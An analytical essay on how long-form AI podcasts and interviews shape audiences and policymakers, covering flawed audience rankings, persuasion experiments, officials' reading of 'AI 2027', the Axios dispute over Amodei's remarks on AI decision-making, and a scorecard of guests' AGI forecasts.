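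Abramovitch's survey shows what people call Patel, not how much he influences them. A laboratory researcher could have changed her mind about safety because of Patel's interview with Christiano and still not think of him as an AI safety YouTuber. Chen has the better argument if the aim is to measure influence. Leaving Patel out makes sense for a guide to donations, since a show with several sponsors presumably doesn't need them. But the ranking can't be used to judge whether long interviews work, because it omits the most prominent example.

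### A creator corrects the figures

One of the video creators replied with a long list of errors in the ranking. Some concerned his own work, for which he calculated 389 adjusted minutes per dollar, while Abramovitch had listed 18. He had a reason to want better numbers, and he complained that Abramovitch had refused his offer to help before publication. But he linked to his data, and two of his corrections matter for every podcast.

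Abramovitch credited 17 million views to a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The creator pointed out that this was the total for the institute's whole YouTube channel, including about 12 million views of three films on autonomous weapons and nuclear war. He added up the views of the podcast's own episodes and got about one million.

The second is about how much of an episode people watch. Viewers watched about 40% of a good 12-minute video of his, but an average of 12% of his most popular podcasts. He concluded that 33% was about three times too high for podcasts.

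An invented example shows the difference this makes. Suppose 100,000 people open a 90-minute interview:

| | At 33% watched | At 12% watched |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per view | 29.7 | 10.8 |
| Total minutes | 2,970,000 | 1,080,000 |

Using the lower figure removes almost two million minutes. But that figure comes from one creator's podcasts, and Patel's subscribers may well be more patient. Hosts can see these statistics for their own shows, and publishing them would settle the matter quickly.

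Even at 12%, the podcast holds each viewer for more than twice as long as the short video does. Twelve per cent of 90 minutes is nearly 11 minutes, while 40% of 12 minutes is just under five. Long podcasts did badly in the ranking partly for a separate reason, which is that they are expensive to make for the number of people who open them.

Different viewing patterns can also produce the same average. In the example, all 100,000 viewers might have watched only the first 11 minutes, or 12,000 might have watched everything while the rest left at once. The total is the same, but in the first case nobody hears an explanation that comes an hour into the recording. A viewer who leaves Christiano's episode early might know its alarming title but none of his conditions. For an argument with several steps, the number of people who reach the end would be more informative than the total minutes watched.

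Some view counts include people who came through advertisements. The creator said that several podcasts pay YouTube to promote their episodes, and that this shows in how few likes they get. He considered 50 likes on a video with 20,000 views 20 to 40 times too few for an audience that found the video by itself. He didn't object to hosts buying advertisements, but argued that if the new viewers don't engage, the show's cost-effectiveness is basically the price of the advertisements.

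He also found the quality scores hard to defend. He and Labenz had planned to publish one of the creator's interviews on both their shows, and ended up sharing a different one. Yet Abramovitch's scores implied that Labenz's content was 12 times better. Labenz's other episodes may be better, but a factor of 12 is large for two hosts willing to broadcast the same conversation. It is also much larger than the factor of three in dispute over watch time. Better data on watch time would improve the estimate, but anyone who disagrees with Abramovitch about audience quality can still reverse the ranking.

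### From minutes to beliefs

Even perfect audience measurements would show only how much attention people paid, not whether they accepted the argument. A viewer who watches for 90 minutes and decides the guest is a crank adds as much to the total as one who is persuaded.

The formula also counts one person who watches for 100 minutes the same as 100 people who watch for one. Usually the hundredth minute changes a person's mind less than the first, because the main point came early or the person already agreed by then. Abramovitch's defenders can answer that nobody changes career after watching a one-minute clip, and that a difficult argument only makes sense once the viewer has understood several points. Short videos are probably better for telling people that a problem exists, and long ones for explaining it to people who may work on it.

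Counting what viewers do avoids some of this guesswork. In May 2025 a small YouTube channel called Siliconversations released a video made solely to get people to email their political representatives about AI. Viewers sent more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or about one email for every 40 views. Long interviews seldom ask listeners for anything so specific, but when Patel asked his audience to support Branwen, donations reached six figures. That is good evidence that some listeners act on what they hear. However, a few rich listeners could have given most of the money, and donors may have wanted to help a likeable writer without accepting his views on scaling.

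Comparing listeners with non-listeners wouldn't show whether the podcasts change minds. If a poll found that people who listen to AI podcasts expect AGI ten years earlier than other people do, the podcasts might have persuaded them, or they might have started listening because they already expected AGI soon. Only an experiment that randomly assigns some people to listen can separate these explanations.

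### What headlines do

The best-known experimental study of warnings about AI, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

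The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias, which worried participants much more to begin with. Hoes and Gilardi thus found no support, at least among people who had just read a few headlines, for the claim that talk of extinction distracts the public from the damage AI is already doing. Critics of guests like Yudkowsky often make this claim. Politicians and journalists have limited time, so talk of extinction could still draw them away from working on immediate harms.

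The experiments also show that a very small amount of information can change people's survey answers. A two-hour interview doesn't necessarily have a much larger effect. A headline contains one claim and no reason to doubt it, while in an interview the host raises objections and the guest admits to being unsure. LeCun, for example, reassured Fridman about catastrophe but conceded that today's language models are not controllable. That could leave a listener either more or less worried.

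Headline experiments are also weak evidence about timelines, because someone can become more worried about AI without expecting it sooner. Most guests on Patel's show spend more time on when powerful AI will arrive and how it will work than on whether people should fear it. To test for an effect on timelines, an experimenter would have to ask participants for a year or a probability.

Long discussion has had little effect on people who already hold firm views. In Rosenberg and Karger's months-long project with worried and sceptical forecasters, the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The forecasters had far more time than any podcast offers and could question each other, whereas a listener can't question a recording. But their opinions were also unusually well developed, so an ordinary listener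 who has never thought about the subject might move much further.

### Votes before and after a debate

Public debates are closer in length to an interview, and some organisers ask the audience to vote before and after. The Munk Debates in Toronto did this in June 2023 with a motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. About two-thirds of the audience supported the motion at the start and a slightly smaller majority did at the end, so LeCun and Mitchell won under the organisers' rules.

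The small net change could reflect few or many people changing their minds. In a hypothetical audience of 1,000, support for a motion might fall from 650 people to 620 because 30 people switched to opposing it and nobody else moved. It might also fall by that amount because 180 people switched to opposing it and 150 switched the other way, in which case about a third of the audience changed its mind. Organisers could distinguish the two cases by publishing how each person voted both times.

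A debate vote also measures how one side performed against the other. Support for the motion might have risen if Bengio had spoken alone for 90 minutes, which would be more like an interview with a sympathetic host, where nobody has prepared a case against the guest. People who buy tickets to hear four scientists argue about AI aren't typical of the public, although they may be fairly typical of people who listen to podcasts on the subject. Some may also misreport their first vote so that their side appears to gain ground.

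### Testing a whole interview

None of these studies tested a full-length interview. Hoes and Gilardi used headlines, Rosenberg and Karger's forecasters argued with each other, and the Toronto audience watched a debate. It is therefore unknown how much an interview changes beliefs, or in which direction. Hosts who say an episode changed public opinion are guessing, as are critics who say these shows spread panic or hype.

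An experiment could easily test whether listening changes minds. An experimenter could pay volunteers to listen to one of two Patel episodes of similar length, randomly assigning half to the interview with Christiano and half to the one with the historian Sarah Paine. Both groups would hear the same host and spend the same time listening, so any difference in their views of AI afterwards would come from what Christiano said. A third group could read a one-page summary of Christiano's argument. If the summary changed minds just as much, the interview's length would be adding little persuasive power.

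The questions should include a date, a probability and a definition as exact as LEAP's, and the experimenter should ask them again a month later. The experimenter could also ask what Christiano had predicted. If listeners remember "10%" but not the period it covers, that would show that they can forget a forecast's time frame as easily as a headline writer can leave it out.

The main obstacle is size. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each of two groups is

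number per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the share of people who hold a belief and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. It gives an 80% chance of noticing a real difference of that size. If half of people think AI could take over within ten years, and the experimenter wants to detect a change of five percentage points, each group needs 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0025, or 1,600 people. Paying 3,200 people $15 an hour for 90 minutes would cost $72,000.

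Some participants would leave the recording playing in another room. If only 60% listened, a true effect of five points would shrink to three across the whole group. Each group would then need about 4,400 people, and the study would cost about $200,000. Researchers probably prefer headlines because they take only a few seconds to read. But a successful podcast could afford the smaller version of the study, which would cost no more than the top of the range for the computing that Patel and Jerry Han used in their study of training data.

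Paid volunteers differ from people who choose to listen, but a host could run an experiment on the show's own audience. Patel could recommend one of two episodes, picked at random, to each new subscriber and survey both groups a few weeks later. Many would ignore the recommendation, so he would need a lot of subscribers, which he has.

Neither design would provide much evidence about the listeners Chen had in mind when he wanted Patel on the list. Perhaps only a few hundred people have real power over how laboratories and governments handle AI, too few for reliable statistics, and they are unlikely to let an experimenter choose their podcasts. Evidence about them has to come from what they said and did after listening.

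## What reaches policymakers

Officials sometimes mention what they have read or heard about AI, and some of these remarks are specific enough to check. But "influence" can mean anything from hearing an idea to acting on it. It helps to separate four claims, each harder to establish than the one before it:

- **Heard:** an official listened to the interview or read the transcript. Usually the only evidence is the official's own word.
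- **Cited:** an official referred to it in a speech, a hearing or a document.
- **Adopted:** a bill, order or plan contains something that came from it.
- **Decisive:** the decision would have been different without it. To show this, somebody who took part has to explain what changed their mind, or the drafts have to reveal it.

An interview can meet a harder test of influence without meeting an easier one. A senator may quote an interview that only an aide has heard, and a law may contain a podcast guest's idea because the guest also briefed the committee. Quoting an interview doesn't show that it changed a politician's mind, since politicians like to quote people who already agree with them.

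### Vance read the paper

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance talked to Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist who hosts the podcast *Interesting Times*. They mostly discussed immigration, but Vance also talked about AI, in remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces in *AI #117*. Vance was worried that cybersecurity might collapse and that bank accounts would no longer be safe. He told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," but said he hadn't listened to the podcast.

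In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) talked with Daniel Kokotajlo about the paper "AI 2027", his group's scenario for the next few years. In the scenario, AI systems replace programmers in early 2027, then take over AI research, and within about a year become better than people at everything. The American government, fearing China, removes regulations that would slow the AI systems down.

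Vance's remark is good evidence that a detailed forecast of superintelligence reached the vice president. He read the paper and mentioned it in public, so it counts as heard and, loosely, as cited, while the podcast counts as neither. The podcast may still have led him to the paper, because he identified Kokotajlo as somebody Douthat had interviewed, and an appearance on a well-known show can send people to a guest's writing. But Vance didn't say how he had found the paper.

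Kokotajlo told Douthat that his best guess had moved to 2028, and stressed that the scenario was a forecast, not a recommendation. Someone who only read the paper could have missed both points.

The paper doesn't seem to have changed Vance's mind about jobs. He expected fairly slow change, and gave the example that there are more bank tellers today than when the cash machine arrived. He thought truck drivers might get more sleep and better pay. Kokotajlo had told Douthat that a superintelligence could also do whatever new jobs people moved into, and that robots would then replace plumbers and electricians.

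His answer about a pause is harder to interpret. Douthat asked whether the government could stop if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and leave Americans "enslaved" to its AI. Mowshowitz thought this was much better than he would have expected, and took it as an opening bid to pause if China did too. A more pessimistic reader could conclude that reading a warning about an arms race had made Vance want to win it. But Douthat had brought up the pause, so the answer doesn't show that Vance got the idea from the paper. American officials had also worried about losing to China for many years before "AI 2027" came out.

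### An essay and a president's daughter

Mowshowitz concluded from Vance's remark that people should write essays, because "you'd be surprised who might read it". His other example was *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner argued there and in a long interview with Patel that year that the United States had to stay ahead of China in the race to superintelligence. In one of his scenarios, a country with a slight lead uses small drones to destroy its enemies' nuclear submarines.

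According to Mowshowitz, Ivanka Trump read the essay. She had advised her father during his first presidency but held no government post when the essay came out. She could easily have passed the argument on to officials, but her reading the essay doesn't show that she did. It also doesn't show whether Patel's interview reached them.

In both cases, the evidence concerns a written text. That may be a coincidence, but there are practical reasons to expect it. An aide can print an essay, mark the important page and leave it on a desk. A busy official probably also finds reading faster than listening, as Mowshowitz does. But if people in government are more willing to admit reading a paper than listening to a podcast, the comparison unfairly favours essays.

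### A former official calls a host

Ben Buchanan, who had been the top AI adviser in Joe Biden's White House, brought a message from government to a podcast. Ezra Klein interviewed him for an episode released on 4 March 2025, six weeks after Biden left office. In the episode description, reproduced in Podknife's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), Klein wrote that for a couple of months people, including laboratory staff and former White House officials, had been calling to tell him that AGI would arrive during Trump's term and that nobody was ready. Buchanan was one of them.

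Buchanan therefore held his views before the interview and wanted other people to share them. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* describes him as trying to persuade journalists, policymakers and anyone else who would listen. *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, a post that praises the conversation, quotes him telling Klein that his team had been laying a foundation for something that wouldn't arrive during its time in office, and that the next team would have to deal with it. By then the next team was in the White House. A popular podcast gives a former adviser a way to reach his successors, though they may not be listening.

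The episode's main message would have been difficult to adopt because a government can't put a general sense of urgency into a bill. Klein complained to Buchanan that these discussions begin with a technology that may be the most transformative in history and is only two or three years away, and that he gets frustrated when he asks what to do about it. Christiano's later proposal for a pause was specific enough for anyone to recognise in a law.

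Gary Marcus criticized the episode in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*. He agreed that AGI will matter a great deal when it comes, but thought Klein was too certain that it was coming soon. An official who learned about AI only from this episode would have heard a former adviser and a well-known journalist take the same short timeline seriously, but no critic like Marcus.

A non-government policy report, AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, cites the episode in a footnote alongside a White House document on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The report, which is critical of the industry, argues that both the Biden and Trump administrations made the government the "chief enabler" of American AI companies in their race to AGI. Klein's listeners heard a warning that the government wasn't ready, but AI Now used the episode to argue that the government was helping the companies too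 much.

Anyone who searches hearing transcripts, bills and agency reports for the names of podcasts to trace their influence needs to read each result, because an author may cite an interview in order to criticize it. The search would also miss ideas that a staff member heard on a podcast and put in a memo without naming the show.

### Huang had already won on chips

In April 2026 Patel interviewed Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The topics included Nvidia's suppliers, its software and American policy on selling chips to China, according to The Transcript Desk's *Jensen Huang*. The China policy got most of the attention. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* describes the second half of the interview as an often heated argument about exports. Patel argued against the sales and said he was playing devil's advocate, although he supports export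 controls himself.

Dario Amodei had compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Jensen Huang called this "lunacy", according to a short blog post, *Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea' AI Chip Analogy* (2026). He said that treating China as an enemy was a mistake and that China already had enough computing power to be a major competitor. In *Jensen's Puzzling Logic*, Kantrowitz (2026) thought Huang lost his usual calm and gave unconvincing answers about China and Nvidia's competitors, but noted that Nvidia's share price was unaffected.

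Huang had much less to lose in the interview than the argument suggests. The Trump administration had already authorised sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, reversing Biden-era restrictions, after he lobbied hard for the change. The interview can't have caused that decision, but it could have affected later ones about chips. Showing that it did would require an official to mention it or a later rule to contain something distinctive from the conversation.

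Huang has influence in Washington that doesn't depend on podcasts. Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) describes him as influential with the administration. In that interview, he urged Washington to stop letting "science fiction" about AI shape policy. Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* also covers his frustration with "doomers" and their influence in Washington. He has a reason to exaggerate that influence, because a businessman asking for fewer restrictions benefits from portraying his opponents as powerful. But he has spent a lot of time lobbying, so his complaint is some evidence that officials hear the warnings, though not that they hear them on podcasts.

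### Hosts in the White House

Two podcast hosts helped write American AI policy. Sriram Krishnan was the senior White House policy adviser on AI from January 2025 to June 2026. He and his wife, Aarthi Ramamurthy, started a talk show on the audio app Clubhouse in early 2021, and an appearance by Elon Musk quickly drew the app's maximum of 5,000 listeners. The show later became a podcast, *The Aarthi and Sriram Show*, which had more than a million downloads by early 2023. David Sacks, the administration's AI and crypto adviser, co-hosted *All-In*. Both men and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, were credited with writing the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which aimed to spread American AI abroad and remove rules that the administration thought were slowing the industry.

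The plan shows that the opinions of podcast hosts can become government policy, but the hosts put them there as officials. Besides hosting his show, Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, had run products at Microsoft, Facebook and Twitter, and had reportedly helped Musk overhaul Twitter. His show may have helped him get to know powerful people, but investing in their companies would have done that anyway. In office he argued that private companies should be left to build the models ("let them cook"), and as he was leaving he said that under Trump there would be no equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for AI. One would expect a venture capitalist to hold these views whether or not he hosted a podcast.

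Comparing old episodes of the two shows with the plan could show whether the hosts' views stayed the same in office. But even a close match wouldn't show that the shows persuaded anybody, since Trump may have appointed the hosts because he liked the views they already held.

Dean Ball, the plan's lead writer, is a rare example of someone in this field who changed his position and gave a reason. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. A year later he supported its successor, SB 53. He discussed the change in a long podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, but attributed it to the abilities of new "reasoning" models, which had impressed him.

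Officials also use long interviews to present themselves to voters. Vance's June 2026 appearance on *The Diary of a CEO* begins with his childhood and the grandmother who looked after him (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). In another podcast conversation, about faith, family and technology, he called using AI for marital advice "kind of satanic", according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026). Axios also reports that he has argued for innovation without "excessive regulation".

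Those remarks are consistent with what he told Douthat more than a year earlier, when he said his main concerns about AI weren't economic and worried that teenagers might come to prefer a chatbot to a boyfriend or girlfriend. He had discussed young people's dating with the pope that day. This worry seems to come more from his religion and his views on family than from any forecast of superintelligence.

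Researchers can learn more from these interviews about what officials think than about what persuaded them. Mowshowitz thought Vance sounded as if he was giving his real opinions when he talked about chatbots, but not earlier in the interview. The public would not know that Vance had read "AI 2027" if Douthat had not kept asking him about AI at the end of a conversation about something else.

### Amodei's old remarks return

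An interview can also become politically useful years later, when someone looks for quotations. On 25 November 2026, Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, in which Mills (2026) described it as a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Critics told her that this would be a slippery slope towards giving up free will.

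Some of the evidence came from unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company. Mills also cited an old Anthropic slide, made public in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The rest was a list of Amodei's own statements, introduced as areas where "he believes the best choice will be for humans to step back".

| Statement in the Axios list | Where Amodei made it | Context |
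|---|---|---|
| AI systems will run research and be "ordering humans" around | Lex Fridman's podcast, November 2024 | A forecast about biology laboratories |
| In "life-critical, safety-critical cases", people will want to turn decisions over to AI | Douthat's podcast, February 2026 | An exception, just after he said people will often want to stay in charge |
| Fully autonomous weapons may be needed to defend democracy | CBS, February 2026 | If adversaries deploy them first |
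| AI systems might distribute resources among people | His essay "Machines of Loving Grace", 2024 | One possible future economy, perhaps "derived from human values" |

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei answers a question about a biologist's typical day in a future with powerful AI. He expected AI systems to begin as something like graduate students, so that a professor who once had 50 would have 1,000. At some point, he thought, the roles would "flip around" and the AI systems would lead the research. This is a prediction and shouldn't be listed among the choices he considers best. He was plainly enthusiastic about the medical discoveries that might follow, but a moment later, when he was about to talk of "turning loose" AI on clinical trials, he changed the phrase to "harness".

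Nine minutes before that answer, he had guessed that powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027, despite complaining that people would cut the caveats.

The remark to Douthat is closer to what Axios reported. Sozai's machine-made transcript, *Anthropic's CEO*, gives both men the same label, so readers must infer from context who is speaking. Douthat pointed out that the law requires human judges and juries, so keeping humans in charge would be a choice. Amodei agreed and said people would want to make that choice in many cases, even some where humans make worse decisions on average. He then made the exception for life-critical cases, without saying which decisions he meant.

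He then suggested that society's limited ability to adapt "could be one of our defenses", and that AI should enter people's lives no faster than they can humanely absorb it. Axios summarised this as society needing time to adapt, which makes what he described as a safeguard sound like a delay. Axios also said that Amodei had "repeatedly" called it preferable to hand over life-critical decisions, but the article quotes him saying so only once.

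To its credit, Axios includes his statement about staying in charge in the sentence that introduces the list. Readers could also check both remarks in a few minutes, because Axios's link to the Douthat interview opens at about the moment he begins that statement, and its link to Fridman's podcast opens exactly where the passage about research begins.

#### The objection and the response

Amodei replied on X the same day that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it was absurd to suggest he did (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. A second Axios story, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), reports that he opposes letting AI govern but distinguishes this from letting it do a particular job, such as driving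 a car or designing a cancer drug, which he says could save many lives.

He also complained that nobody who had carefully read his writing or interviews could reasonably reach such a conclusion, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a repost of that story. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he didn't address the earlier remarks. He should have addressed them, because the transcripts would have helped his case.

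Axios stood by its reporting. A spokesperson told Castro that the article "speaks for itself" and had covered Anthropic's response at length. The original article gives that response one sentence, which says that Amodei has often advocated human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. The second story, published later that day, gives much more of Amodei's side. Neither Amodei nor Axios publicly compared the quotations with the recordings, which would have resolved more of the dispute than either statement did.

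Amodei has the better case on "free will", a phrase that appears in none of the four statements. His distinction between governing and doing a job also works well for cars and drug research, but less well for autonomous weapons, where the job may include deciding whom to kill. Axios was right that he would let AI make some important decisions, as he openly accepts. They disagree about whether enough of those decisions would add up to a loss of self-government, and Amodei has answered that question only in general terms.

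#### Who used the remarks

Amodei's competitors stood to benefit from the dispute. Axios quoted Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejecting a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman calling for people to keep control of their future. Amodei accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying that they repeated slogans about human control without building anything different. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei. Castro observed that Altman's stated position closely resembles Amodei's, so the public quarrel probably exaggerates their differences.

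The politician in the story is Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate in 2028. He had told *The Axios Show* that week that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Axios placed this remark beside reports that industry leaders fear talk of handing over decisions is feeding a public backlash. Moore doesn't mention Amodei or either interview in the remarks Axios quotes, and he spoke before the article appeared. His remark shows that the subject has political appeal, but he wasn't citing a podcast.

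### Shared views and direct access

Officials and podcast guests may also agree because they have long held the same opinions, or because they listen to the same advisers. In late 2024, Amodei told Fridman how governments change, and his explanation did not involve podcasts. He said that a few people in the US government already saw "the whole picture" about AI, and that they made little progress alone but gained support once they could point to a competitor, such as China. Buchanan fits this description well, since he was convinced before he called Klein.

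Many of these people have also worked for one another's organisations. Ball went from the White House to OpenAI, where he is head of strategic futures. Christiano advised the government while serving on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Krishnan previously worked at Andreessen Horowitz. If a former partner at the firm and a guest on its podcast both oppose regulation, they may have reached that view together years earlier, or they may have the same financial interests.

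The most prominent guests can also speak to governments directly. Amodei and other AI executives attended a meeting with Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026, and Altman spoke at the UN Security Council that month, so neither needs Patel's help to reach a head of state. A researcher without that access might gain much more from a podcast, but officials are also less likely to mention the interview afterwards.

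A hypothetical example shows why an official's agreement with an interview is weak evidence that the official heard it. Suppose one official in ten heard Aschenbrenner's interview, and that 80% of those who heard it talk about a race with China, as do 70% of those who didn't. Hearing an official talk about the race then raises the chance that the official heard the interview from 10% to only about 11%. Repeating a more distinctive detail would be much stronger evidence. If 20% of the officials who heard the interview repeat the detail and only 1% of the others do, the chance rises to 69%.

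Kokotajlo's change of date could have helped show where an official had picked up his forecast. In the weeks after the Douthat episode, an official who attributed a 2027 forecast to him could have got it from the paper, but one who said 2028 was more likely to have heard the interview or talked to someone who had.

The shared-views explanation is convincing for competition with China and for light regulation, which many officials favoured before they had heard of any of these guests. It is less convincing for Vance's knowledge of "AI 2027", since he is unlikely to have learned about one particular scenario from general worries about China. He must have got it from the paper or from somebody who had read it, and he says he read it. But knowing about the scenario doesn't show that he based a decision on it. A memo that recommended an episode, followed by a change in a draft order, would be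 much better evidence that an interview had affected policy.

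## How forecasts made in interviews have turned out

To check a forecast, a listener needs to know what is supposed to happen and by what date. A probability helps separate a bad forecast from an unlucky one, because if the event doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 95% chance was more wrong than someone who gave it 20%. Guests rarely supply all three. Patel's interviews from 2023 and 2024 are now old enough to check, but in four of the best known, the guests gave probabilities only for events that are still years away.

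### Four interviews from 2023 and 2024

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023, Patel asked Dario Amodei when AI would reach something like human level. Amodei said it depended on the threshold and chose a modest one. He thought that within two or three years somebody might talk to a model for an hour and find it "basically like a generally well educated human". He said this "could happen" but gave no odds, and said the main thing that would prevent it was a slowdown for safety reasons. He added that such a model might still be unable to take over most AI research or seriously change the economy.

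A critic later summarised Amodei's forecast as predicting something like AGI, which is unfair because Amodei had excluded most of what people mean by the term. Patel's 2026 version, which Mowshowitz disputed, is also stricter than the original, because it requires the system to be hard to tell from a person. The forecast came true as originally worded. By August 2026 a model could talk for an hour about law, cooking or calculus and sound at least as well educated as most people.

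Amodei has also assessed his own forecasts. When Patel asked him on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 what had changed most since they last spoke, he said the technology had advanced about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there", though he wasn't sure he would have predicted the specific direction of code. A margin of a year or two is very wide for a forecast of two or three years.

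Some of Amodei's other statements in 2023 can't be graded. He expected spending on the largest models to rise about 100-fold but gave no date. When Patel asked why models that had memorised so much had never made a discovery, Amodei thought they were "just on the cusp" of putting facts together. He had in mind biology, where knowing many facts helps, but the main run of discoveries came in mathematics.

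Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a forecast that is much easier to score. In October 2023, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder) — 2028 AGI, superhuman alignment, new architectures*, he put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%. He defined AGI as a machine that can do the sorts of mental tasks that people can typically do. He would test for it by giving the machine a very broad set of tasks and then inviting people to look for an ordinary task it fails. If they couldn't find one, he would conclude that AGI had probably arrived. He also made clear that "by 2028" meant by the end of that year, joking that someone would tell him in 2029 that he was wrong and he would have to point out that he had only said 50%.

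Legg's forecast had hardly changed in 12 years. In 2011 he wrote that it was a log-normal distribution (a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates) with a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025. The halfway point on such a curve comes before the mean, at about 2027 if he was counting from 2011. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports a later interview in which he kept the date but called the milestone "minimal AGI". "Full AGI", which could also develop new scientific theories or compose symphonies, would follow three to six years later. Minimal AGI is close to what he had described to Patel, so the new label did not change his forecast.

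Paul Christiano first appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast a few days after Legg, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. Patel asked him when AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that collects a star's energy. Christiano gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040, and warned that he hadn't revisited these numbers for at least six months. When Patel pressed him on how they fitted together, Christiano said there was about a 50% chance that a much larger model would be clever enough to do people's jobs, and another 50% chance that fitting it into workplaces would take a lot of tedious work. He said "all these numbers are pretty made up." He noticed that these guesses would imply something like 60% by 2040, and said he had no idea which figure he would endorse on reflection.

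By November 2026 he gave superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if nobody slowed down. That is a different event from the one he forecast in 2023, but he said then that a Dyson sphere might be a couple of years away once AI of about human level was doing people's jobs, and only weeks or months away once AI could do all human mental work. Superintelligence by late 2027 would therefore put the Dyson sphere within reach before 2030, so his 15% has probably at least doubled, provided development continues at full speed. Revising the number after three years of new evidence wouldn't make the 2023 forecast wrong, and neither of its dates has passed.

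In May 2024, while still at OpenAI, John Schulman told Patel in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder) — Reasoning, RLHF, & plan for 2027 AGI* that he expected models to be able to carry out a whole coding project within one or two years. Given high-level instructions, the model would write the files, test them, look at the output and perhaps try again. That is a good description of the coding agents that followed, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which became generally available in May 2025. Schulman had an advantage because he was describing a kind of training that he expected his own company to do more of.

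The episode's title overstates Schulman's forecast, since he did not predict AGI in 2027. Patel asked him to imagine that it arrived the following year, and Schulman said he didn't think it would, but that it "could be two or three years instead". At the end, Patel asked for his median date for AI replacing his own job, and he said "maybe five years". Schulman has since changed employers, so scoring that forecast requires deciding which job he meant.

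| Speaker | What would happen | Due | Probability | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023 | AI talks for an hour like a well-educated person | August 2025 to August 2026 | None | Borne out, on a loose test |
| Amodei, 2023 | Spending on the largest models rises about a hundredfold | No date | None | Too vague |
| Legg, 2023 | AGI, meaning the mental tasks people can typically do | End of 2028 | 50% | Undecided |
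| Christiano, 2023 | AI able to build a Dyson sphere | 2030 | 15% | Undecided |
| Christiano, 2023 | The same | 2040 | 40% | Undecided |
| Schulman, 2024 | AI carries out whole coding projects | May 2025 to May 2026 | None | Borne out |
| Schulman, 2024 | No AGI in 2025 | End of 2025 | None | Borne out |
| Schulman, 2024 | AI replaces him in his job | About May 2029 | 50%, since he gave a median | Undecided |

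None of the eight forecasts has missed, but that may make the guests look better than they deserve. The three that came true had no probability attached, and the four with a probability aren't due yet, so nobody can yet judge whether the guests' confidence was appropriate. Amodei's 2025 forecast that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, which was not among the eight, missed. Critics could hold him to it because it gave a number and a short deadline.

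### "AGI is still a decade away"

On 17 October 2025 Patel released an interview with Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had led Tesla's work on self-driving cars. Patel called it "AGI is still a decade away", and for several days people in the technology industry argued about whether it had burst the AI bubble.

Karpathy's ten-year forecast was originally about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel first asked why he had called this the decade of agents and not the year of agents. Karpathy said he was reacting to over-prediction in the industry. By an agent he meant something like an employee or intern Patel might hire. He said nobody was hiring AI for such jobs because "they just don't work". In his view, agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer properly and didn't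 remember what people told them. He thought fixing all this would take about ten years.

Patel asked why it would take ten years and not one or 50. Karpathy replied that he had spent about 15 years watching people make predictions and seeing how they turned out. The problems seemed to him solvable but difficult, and "if I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me." The number in the title therefore rests on one expert's intuition.

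Willison (2025), a programmer who writes a widely read blog, noted the next day in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that Karpathy was using "agent" differently from him. Willison had just accepted that 2025 was the year of agents. Both could be right, because a program that writes and tests code by itself may still be unable to do an intern's job.

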